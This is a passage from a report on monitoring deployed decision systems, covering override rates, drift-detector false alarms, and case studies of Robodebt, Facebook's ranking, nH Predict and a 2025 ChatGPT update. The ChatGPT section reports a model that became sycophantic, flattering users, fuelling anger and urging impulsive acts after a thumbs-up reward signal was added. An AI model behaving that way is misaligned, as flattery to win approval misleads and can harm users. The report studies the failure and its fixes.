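Frequent overrides are weaker evidence that a model needs revision than successful ones. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, but most of the judges did worse than the algorithm, so revising it to match their decisions would have made it less accurate. Even successful overrides do not always mean that a model needs revision, because staff may use information that developers cannot easily turn into an input, such as fear in a hotline caller's voice.

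A sudden change in the override rate can be more informative than its level. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, in the first half of 2023. Staff overrode the eight most troublesome stable alerts about 95% of the time and most of the other alerts about 75% of the time, so a rule that flagged every high rate would have flagged nearly all of them.

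Overrides of one alert rose sharply in April. The alert warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Technical staff found no fault in its logic and no recent changes to it. Interviews revealed that the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time, and that nurses at the worst-affected site thought the alert fell outside their job. A replayed panel would have correctly found no fault in the software, but the alert still needed a redesign because hospital practice had changed.

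### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Fewer overrides may mean that a system has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. The reviewer in the earlier example made 94 overrides in 1,000 cases, and 72 after the supplier had halved the system's error rate. If the system had stayed the same and she had become less attentive, she might also have made 72 overrides, correcting 32 errors and overriding 40 correct outputs. But 88 final decisions would then be wrong, compared with 64 under the improved system.

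Staff may also keep quiet because a system's mistakes benefit them. The FDIC warns that users are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage, and tend to focus on whatever affects their own measured performance or pay. A sales team might report every good customer a credit model rejects but none of the bad ones it accepts.

Staff cannot override a recommendation that the system never makes. Wright and colleagues found that alerts which fail to fire are particularly difficult to detect. To tell whether a system is performing well or failing to raise alerts, an organisation could have experts review a random sample of accepted recommendations and of cases where the system recommended nothing. It could also plant errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

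### Reading the comments

The reasons staff give for overriding a system can be more useful than the number of overrides. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied 120 alert rules at a Boston hospital group, each with at least ten written override comments. They read samples of the comments, checked patient records, and found that 62 of the rules were broken and another 13 could be improved. One alert about low potassium appeared whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. After it was repaired, it appeared 474 times a week, down from 977.

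The researchers counted a rule as broken if it had misfired even once, so some of these faults may have been minor. How often staff commented on an alert predicted faulty rules no better than chance. A simple search for angry words in the comments did better, as 16 of the 20 rules it ranked highest were faulty, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Comments also exposed rules that had been broken from the start, which monitoring for changes in an alert's frequency would miss.

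User comments can also reveal faults quickly. In *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022) describe a test version of an alert about a drug interaction during anaesthesia that was accidentally released and appeared for every adult patient. Complaints sent through a feedback link in the alert reached the technical team within minutes of clinics opening, and the team fixed the fault within four hours of the alert's release. Reports through the ordinary help desk arrived later.

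These hospitals had people who read the comments every working day. Without that, staff may enter little useful information in a box for reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that staff selected no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. They typed their own explanation in fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those explanations were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

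### Tracking what the system does not measure

A system can pass every replay and still do increasing harm, because replay can't show that the objective was wrong from the start or that new options have made it more damaging. The organisation therefore has to check the unmeasured values directly.

A hospital could ask clinicians to judge the needs of 50 patients each month without seeing the system's scores. The sample should include patients whom the system ranked too low for any doctor to consider. If the share of low-ranked patients with serious unmet needs rises, the score is serving its purpose less well, whether or not the software has changed. With 50 low-ranked patients and a true share of 20%, a monthly estimate could easily be off by 11 percentage points. Combining eight months of reviews would reduce this to about 4 points, but the hospital would take longer to notice a problem.

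Reviewers' standards can drift too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises teams to ask, when a test fails, whether the system, the case or the evaluator changed. The hospital could put a few previously reviewed cases into each month's sample without telling the clinicians. If the clinicians now judge the same patients to be sicker, part of the apparent rise in need comes from a change in their standards.

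If an organisation isn't measuring users' satisfaction, it can survey them. A company could ask users the same questions every quarter, in a survey like the one Milli and colleagues ran on Twitter. Comparing its ranking with a chronological list would help it tell a change in the ranking from a change in what people were posting.

### Setting thresholds and living with false alarms

Someone has to decide in advance which results will start a review. Abraham and Bucknall propose a full re-evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals change substantially, updated documentation when its behaviour drifts past a threshold, and disclosure when a provider changes a component such as a prompt or filter. Their proposal is for providers, but an organisation could adapt it to its own system.

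| Signal | What starts a review | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | Any new version | Replay the panel |
| Panel | A reversed trade-off pair, or more changes than repeat runs produce | Read the changed cases |
| Mix of recommendations | A stability index above the range seen in normal months | Replay the panel |
| Overrides | The rate doubles or halves | Read comments and speak to staff |
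| Expert review | Unmet need above an agreed limit | Re-examine the objective |

The stability index needs particular care because two samples rarely match exactly, even when nothing has changed. With *k* categories, *n* new cases and *m* old ones, chance alone produces an average index of roughly (*k* − 1)·(1/*n* + 1/*m*). In the hospital example, with 200 recommendations in each month, this average is 0.02 and chance would rarely push the index above 0.06, so the result of 0.14 probably reflects a real change. With 50 recommendations in each month, chance could produce anything up to about 0.24, so 0.14 would mean little. A common alarm threshold of 0.2 would miss the probable change in the larger sample and sometimes cause a false alarm in the smaller one.

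In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested that threshold by simulating 30 days of monitoring on data that never drifted. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Another standard method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, raised a false alarm on less than one day in 30 on average and detected large drifts well. A third, maximum mean discrepancy, also raised few false alarms but missed almost all the drift. The study used one public dataset and simulated drift only by shifting people's ages, so the ranking of methods may differ elsewhere.

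Monitoring more measures produces more false alarms. If a hospital checks 20 independent measures every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that week. A stricter threshold for each measure would reduce false alarms but could also hide real changes. Singh reports both effects, although the published counts of false-alarm days are the same with and without the stricter threshold.

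*KAISEN* (2026), a tool for checking the fairness of clinical risk models, shows the same conflict. Its monitor compared patients who were uninsured or on public insurance with those who had commercial insurance. At one setting it caught 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. *KAISEN* suggests choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance and setting the threshold with data from the population the model serves, rather than using a standard threshold. It also warns that a monitor with no false alarms may be so slow that a damaged model keeps scoring patients.

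An organisation could also monitor only for harmful changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test that raises an alarm when a model's performance drops by more than a set amount, while limiting the chance of a false alarm. This would spare staff from investigating a new clinic whose patients the system handles well. But the test depends on how the organisation measures performance. If a hospital measured the accuracy of cost predictions, the test would not alert it to patients whose illness never produces a bill.

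How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the response each alarm triggers. Replaying 200 cases may take an analyst an afternoon, so a hospital can do it on weak evidence. Suspending the software is much more disruptive and should usually wait until someone has read the changed cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises reviewers who are tired of alarms to find the cause before raising the threshold.

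## Case reports: warnings that did and did not change a system

A warning changes a system only if someone with power over that system acts on it. Four cases provide enough evidence to examine what the system's owners were trying to increase, who noticed the harm, where the warning went, how managers responded, and what finally changed the system.

The best evidence concerns Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, because two official inquiries examined witnesses and internal papers. OpenAI's published account of a faulty ChatGPT update is persuasive where the company admits mistakes, but the company chose what to disclose. Most of the evidence about Facebook's 2018 ranking change comes from leaked documents that staff wrote for one another, though journalists selected the passages. The evidence about nH Predict, an American insurer's tool for predicting how long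 patients will need care, is the weakest because it consists largely of allegations that the company denies.

### An unlawful debt calculation in Australia

Australians who receive benefits report what they earn each fortnight, and their payments legally depend on those amounts. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services checked these reports against tax records, which gave annual earnings. It divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that the report was right or repay money.

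Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. Her income averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the department would suspect her of hiding $13,000 over the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, although she had correctly reported earning nothing.

Human Services had evidence from the start that averaging was a poor way to calculate debts. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023) outlines the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry. In Human Services' 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff worked out manually. But the government wanted savings and budgeted for $4.8 billion.

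Many people objected to robodebt. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an assistant director at Human Services who had reservations in 2014 because colleagues were proposing the idea without testing it. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) quotes a tax official who asked the department to "cease and desist" from using tax data until it could give assurances about how it used the data. The table lists some of the main warnings.

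| When | Who gave the warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | Human Services removed averaging from the written proposal but kept using it |
| 2016–17 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | She went to her supervisor, her directors and finally the department's secretary, who did not engage with her concerns |
| March 2017 | An appeals tribunal, which ruled averaging unlawful | Human Services did not appeal, and went on averaging |
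| 2017 | A director at the tax office | Human Services replied that the work had to continue |
| Mid-2017 | Consultants at PwC | Human Services never took delivery of their critical report |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, an outside law firm | Social Services paid for the draft advice but never had it finalised |

The lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for benefits law, had the best chance of stopping the scheme. They advised that calculating debts from averaged income might be unlawful, and in January 2015 their department told Human Services that the plan needed new legislation. In March, a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

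*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's later investigation of six people, found that a Human Services manager, Mark Withnell, had deliberately misled Social Services by telling its officials that the scheme would not involve averaging. Social Services dropped its objection because Human Services appeared to have accepted it. The Commission also criticised a senior Social Services official, Serena Wilson, for failing to check afterwards that Human Services had kept its word. An objector who accepts a promise to change a system needs a way to check that the change was made.

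The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an investigation into Robodebt in January 2017. Both later inquiries into the scheme found that Wilson misled the Ombudsman's office. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report relied heavily on a written assurance from Social Services that the scheme was lawful. The two departments then cited the report as independent evidence that it was lawful, although the report was partly based on Social Services' own assurance.

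In early 2017, Human Services began requiring a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. Because this change left the method itself in place, staff still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations over the following three financial years.

Appeals had the same weakness. In 2016 and 2017 the tribunal overturned several debts based on averaging. This helped the people who had appealed, but the department had no working system for spotting rulings that affected everyone else. Correcting one person's case can also protect a system from challenge. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, Human Services recalculated it within days, and the Royal Commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging.

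Court action eventually ended the scheme. The department sought proper legal advice to respond to Masterton's case, and in September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of the averaging process were unlawful. In November, about five years after the first legal warning, the responsible minister told the department to stop. By then, according to Mortgage Business, the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who were caught up in the scheme and died by suicide. The scheme saved the government an estimated $406 million but cost it $971 million, a net loss of $565 million.

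The Royal Commission blamed the pressure to find savings, a rushed timetable and a culture in which officials were afraid to deliver bad news. In the 2015 pilot, for example, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department, far more than it had assumed. But a manager stopped a draft briefing on the results from going to the secretary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of benefits law and its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly.

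The two inquiries disagreed about Scott Morrison, who was Minister for Social Services in early 2015. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew of earlier advice that the plan needed legislation and did not ask why that advice had disappeared. The Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he was entitled to rely on his officials, since the plan was one of 51 proposals in his budget submission. It found that Withnell and Wilson had acted corruptly but that the other four people, including Morrison and the former secretary of Human Services, had not. It did not refer either of them for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence against Withnell or Wilson. It did agree with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments responded to warnings.

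Two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with warnings from staff. Managers should consult frontline workers when designing a programme, and should have a process for reviewing and answering their feedback. Another two deal with unfinished legal advice. Officials must now either complete the advice within three months or record their reasons for abandoning it. By February 2026 the government had told the Anti-Corruption Commission that most of the recommendations on government lawyers were in force, along with those on legal advice in budget proposals and on responses to the Ombudsman.

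### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

Developers train such a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

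Adding a new signal can change which answer a system favours, even if nobody removes the old one. In an invented example, the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. The candid answer scores 0.5 points higher overall if the main signal has 70% of the weight and users' ratings have 30%, but the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher if the two are weighted equally.

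Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. The users with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process included no test for it.

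The managers therefore had to weigh good results against the testers' vague unease, and they went with the results. OpenAI now calls this "the wrong call". The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the developers had trained the model partly to raise those ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in such a trial. The testers were the only people in the process judging the model by something else.

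The testers could also appeal to OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from those it wanted. A test based on the Model Spec's guidance on sycophancy would have let the testers quantify their concern.

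Once the update was public, OpenAI acted quickly. It watched early use and feedback for two days and decided by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to change its launch process. Before the update, its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It used tests of problems such as deception mainly to track progress. It now says that deception, unreliability and personality problems can block a launch too, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. It promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, in some cases run an early trial with volunteers who give direct feedback, and announce even subtle updates.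 It had not announced this update in advance because it expected little to change, so a business using ChatGPT would have had no reason to check its answers that weekend.

These are OpenAI's own promises, and its explanation of the cause is an early assessment. But the company had little to gain by admitting that it had overruled its testers, so that part of its account is probably reliable.

### Facebook's points for comments and reshares

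In January 2018 Facebook changed the ranking of posts in its News Feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen relationships and improve well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from leaked documents that the company was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave.

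Facebook measured meaningful interaction with points. A like was worth 1, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The formula did not distinguish warm exchanges from quarrels.

A BuzzFeed post that made fun of White people drew 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* puts the value of a comment at 15 to 30 points, depending on its length. At those rates, the comments were worth about as much as 240,000 to 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

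The change was a partial success by the company's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive emailed Facebook to complain that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and put his staff under pressure to produce them. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and so had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's data scientists took the email seriously and cited it in a memo.

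In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in several countries had noticed the same thing. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This is the party's own account, and parties may like to blame an algorithm for their tone. But it fits Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's ranking favoured angry posts.

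Facebook staff also suggested remedies. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts that reach people with no connection to the original author. Colleagues later focused on a part of the ranking formula that promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

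Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the disputed metric. If that metric was high partly because people were arguing, a change that reduced the arguments would also lower the metric and so fail his condition.

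In August 2021, more than a year later, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. By then user surveys had shown that people wanted less political content. The company had also faced public criticism over the attack on the US Capitol that January, so it is hard to tell how much the staff's earlier arguments contributed.

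Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, found that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes since 2017. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee's early warning that this could favour controversial posts and let in more spam. By September 2020 reactions were worth between 0 and 2 points. A blogger's summary of the same reporting, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, adds that the company eventually cut the value of "angry" to zero and that engagement did not suffer. If so, Facebook could have made that correction years earlier with little loss of engagement.

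Facebook disputed the broader charge. Backstrom said that people will exploit any system that optimises for something, which was why the company had a team to find and limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook causes political division in general, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint from Facebook's own staff that the ranking rewarded people for making division worse.

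### A predicted length of stay that may have become a target

Private companies such as UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sells the care-management score, also run Medicare plans. After a hospital stay, some members need weeks of care in a skilled nursing facility. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate what care these patients will need.

The most serious allegation is that managers set clinical employees who used the algorithm's estimates a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days. It comes from an investigation by the health news site STAT, based on internal documents and summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

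If this is accurate, it left staff very little discretion. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to an employee's average, she could let one patient stay three days longer but would have to make up most of that by discharging others sooner. In either case, an employee whose performance review depended on agreeing with the program would have little practical freedom to use a formal right to override it.

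Such a goal would also make the program look better than it was. If staff end each stay close to the predicted date, the predictions will look accurate to an auditor who compares them with actual stays, and overrides will be rare. To find out whether patients were leaving too early, the auditor would need a measure that staff were not working towards, such as how many patients were soon readmitted.

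UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that the program is a guide to the help a patient may need, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit "has no merit".

Patients and their families filed that lawsuit in November 2023. The judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A court may therefore have to decide whether employees really make the decisions they sign off if their employer expects them to agree with a program.

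The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that nH Predict contributed, but some of the increase may have had other causes, because naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software. UnitedHealth also gave evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

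In the same order, dated 9 March 2026, the court told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the program's development goals and on performance reviews and pay for the staff who recommend how much care patients should get. UnitedHealth must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. It does not have to hand over the source code, but the other documents matter more in this dispute because a target for staff would appear in a performance review, not in the software. They may also show whether any employee objected and how the board responded.

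Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and the court does not expect the case to be ready for trial until about December 2027. In August 2026, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to add a new defence about premiums.

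### Why some warnings worked sooner

OpenAI withdrew its update within days of launch. Facebook took almost two years after its first bad user surveys to make a limited change, and Robodebt continued for five years after the first legal advice against it. The quality of the warnings does not explain these differences in response time. The legal advice was specific, written and correct, while OpenAI's testers could say only that something felt wrong.

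A better explanation is how much each organisation stood to lose by going back. OpenAI still had the previous version and could restore it in a day. Human Services would have had to give up savings that the government had already counted in its budget, and every month of delay added to the debts it would later have to refund. A manager who doubts a system therefore has most reason to speak up early, when the organisation has the least to lose by agreeing, although there is also the least evidence of harm at that stage.

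It also mattered who would have to admit a mistake. The Robodebt Royal Commission thought some officials avoided seeking independent legal advice because they expected it to confirm that the scheme was unlawful, which would have raised questions about their own conduct. The secretary who took over Human Services in 2017 had not helped design the scheme, and she asked whether it was lawful. Her chief lawyer assured her that it was. The Commission found no reasonable basis for that assurance and noted that candid advice would have exposed the lawyer's earlier silence.

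Of these four cases, Facebook's change for civic and health posts came closest to a successful internal challenge. Staff tested a smaller role for one part of the formula and showed a benefit, and the company adopted the change for those subjects. A narrow proposal with test results was easier to accept than a general complaint that the site had become angrier. But the change came late, and it succeeded only where managers were prepared to put something else ahead of engagement.

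Rubins and colleagues describe a better example of a fast response. Technical staff fixed a faulty anaesthesia alert within hours of the first complaints, but the alert had gone live by accident, so nobody had to defend it. When staff challenge a system's objective, they are usually challenging a senior colleague's deliberate choice.

### The warnings that nobody investigates

These four cases are well known because something went wrong, or allegedly did. They show how organisations can lose or suppress a warning, but not how often this happens. If Human Services had accepted the legal advice in January 2015, there would have been no Royal Commission, and the only trace of a successful challenge would have been a budget proposal that officials had dropped.

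Cases like these also make warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 20 updates, and two turn out to be harmful. If the company launches all 20, the public will hear only about the two in which managers ignored a correct warning, and not about the 18 in which the testers' worry was unfounded. A rule that any such doubt should stop a launch would have prevented both failures but also held back 18 good updates.

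Whether it is worth delaying an update because testers are uneasy depends on how much harm a bad update would do compared with a delay. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it did not report in its account how often testers had been uneasy about the ones that went well. Without that figure, outsiders can tell that the testers were right in April 2025, but not how much weight their unease usually deserves.

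## Interviews and surveys of staff who use or build the systems

Unlike the people who warned about Robodebt and Facebook, employees who notice a problem and keep quiet usually leave no written record, so researchers have to ask them. In interviews and surveys, staff describe four barriers to speaking up: not seeing the fault, lacking the authority to do anything about it, expecting punishment, and expecting that nothing will change. Each barrier needs its own remedy. Training, for example, does not help a nurse who already knows that a score is wrong but cannot change it.

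### Not seeing the fault

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call workers and four supervisors at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, where a software fault had once produced wrong risk scores. Most had used the score for years but knew very little about how it worked. The county publishes technical documents about the score online but had told its staff little, fearing they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

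The workers instead experimented by guessing a score before they ran it, or by running it with and without a particular relative to see how much that person added. Their guesses were often good, but some of their beliefs were wrong. They thought that more people in a report meant a higher score. Extra parents and alleged perpetrators do raise it, but extra children lower it. One worker told the researchers that the allegation made no difference, then saw a score rise on a case with new allegations. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information, and had no way to tell whether this was a fault.

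Workers found it easier to criticise the choice of what to predict. The score predicts events over the next two years, such as a child's removal from home, but the workers wanted to know whether a child was in danger now. One pointed out that an investigation makes removal more likely, since only the agency can remove a child.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combined interviews at the same hotline with records of its decisions. Investigation rates for Black and White children differed by 9 percentage points when workers decided, and would have differed by 20 points if the county had followed the algorithm alone. These figures come from the first version of the data. The county updated the data in April 2022, and *Extended Analysis of “How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions”*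 (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis. A narrower gap does not prove that the decisions were better, because one group of children may be in greater need. The algorithm was also better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was trained on, though the workers had a different aim.

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes how radiologists at a large US teaching hospital had difficulty with unexplained AI results. Researchers studied 40 radiologists over ten months, through more than 500 hours of observation and 33 interviews, many of them short conversations during work. Three departments used AI tools to help diagnose lung cancer, breast cancer and delayed bone growth in children. None of the tools gave reasons for its results, and all three disagreed with the radiologists more often than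 not.

Only the lung radiologists regularly investigated these disagreements. They zoomed in on the spot the tool had marked, scrolled through neighbouring images and checked older scans. One had missed three areas that the tool marked, and after a closer look he accepted two and rejected the third. The breast radiologists mostly dismissed the tool's marks, and one said of its result, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." They each assessed over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes per case on average.

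None of the tools provided explanations for its results, so a lack of explanation cannot account for the difference. The lung radiologists were also busy, but they had more to examine in their scans and believed the tool found things they had missed.

The breast radiologists' behaviour looks like the opposite of the automation bias in the mammography experiment, possibly because they formed their own opinion before they saw the tool's output. It is unclear whether they were right to ignore the tool, because the hospital did not have full information on patients' later outcomes. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back about an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague then judged it benign.

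Employers can help staff see faults by telling them what a score predicts and what raised it in a given case, and by giving them time to check. In a 2026 survey by the website Nurse.org, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 60% of nurses with AI at work said their employer had not trained them adequately. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that the share of nurses who named lack of knowledge among their top three concerns fell from 36% in 2024 to 22% in 2026, and that trust is now the main barrier. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because McKinsey asked what holds back adoption, and a nurse can know enough to use a tool without knowing when it fails.

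*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

### Lacking the authority to act

More than 2,300 members of National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, answered a survey in early 2024. Where hospitals used software to assess things like pain or wounds from images and sound, 29% of nurses said they could not change its assessments. Where hospitals used scores to predict complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change them.

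The union was campaigning for a pause on AI in healthcare and bargaining over it with employers. It has not said how many members did not respond to the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Its magazine article *Risky Business* also makes the result sound broader than it was. It reports that 29% of nurses could not override AI software, but does not mention that the figure applied to one type of system.

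Nurses who cannot change a score may still be able to act against it, for example by calling a doctor, but this is harder when the score determines staffing. Half of the respondents said their employer used software to estimate how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need, and 69% of those nurses said its results did not match their own assessments. The survey cannot show whether the nurses or the software were right, but a nurse who is right and cannot correct the figure may have too few colleagues on the next shift.

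Hwang, who edits the union's magazine, describes one remedy in the form of a contract that gives registered nurses the final decision on how many hours of care patients need. A nurse quoted in the article says nurses must now enforce the contract. Staff may also need guidance on when to use such a right. The bankers and recruiters interviewed for the Joint Research Centre asked for this kind of guidance.

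When staff have no formal right to object, a correct objection may succeed only by luck. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada whose hospital's software flagged an elderly patient for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, and refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a different treatment. The hospital would not discuss the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

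Software engineers often lack authority as well, despite their skills and pay. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey of 115 engineers who had had ethical concerns about their work and interviews with 21 of them, all conducted in 2022. Most were experienced and lived in North America or Europe. They volunteered through social media, programming forums and a meetup, so the results cannot show how common such concerns are. Many of the concerns were about weapons or advertising, but some involved systems that monitored or made decisions about people.

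One engineer's manager wanted an app that tracked employees' locations. The engineer proposed switching off the tracking whenever employees left the work site. The manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the change, saying it was too much work. A better explanation would not have helped, because the manager already understood the problem, and the engineer needed the power to assign someone to fix it.

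### Expecting punishment

In Allegheny County, an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode investigations that the score had made mandatory. Nobody interviewed knew of an official limit on overrides, but several sensed that they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some said they occasionally followed the score against their own judgement, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

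Staff may not recognise how much an algorithm's score affects their decisions, so a questionnaire alone can miss its influence. One call worker said the score had never changed their recommendation, but Kawakami and colleagues watched the same worker switch from closing a case to recommending an investigation after seeing a score that was high but below the threshold for a mandatory investigation.

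The county had a good reason to count overrides, since a change in the rate can reveal a fault. Managers could explain the count's purpose and keep it out of individual performance reviews so that it doesn't frighten staff.

Some of the engineers received explicit threats. One worked on software that rounded map coordinates when checking whether a property qualified for insurance, and the rounding could wrongly deny people cover. He suggested adding a third answer, "check further", for properties near a boundary. The client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him if he did not do the work, and he resigned. Another engineer objected to a job-matching project for refugees, and a director told him his career in the aid sector was more or less over.

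How much a threat deters someone depends on their circumstances. Engineers mentioned children, debts and medical conditions as reasons to stay quiet. One said that Indian engineers on US work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and do not quickly find another. Another found it easier to act because he had just inherited life insurance money. An employer cannot remove all these pressures, but it can protect people from dismissal or a bad reference for raising a concern, and let them raise it with someone other than the manager who assigned the work.

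Some engineers found it easier to speak up where they trusted their managers, but others found it harder to confront a boss they liked. One said that working remotely had made it easier to object because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

### Expecting no effect

Allegheny staff who overrode a mandatory investigation had to write down their reasons. The score's designers hoped that this would encourage reflection and produce feedback about errors. But staff found writing the reasons tedious and rarely received a useful reply. Replies tended to explain why the score was right. One participant concluded that "there's no point" in giving feedback.

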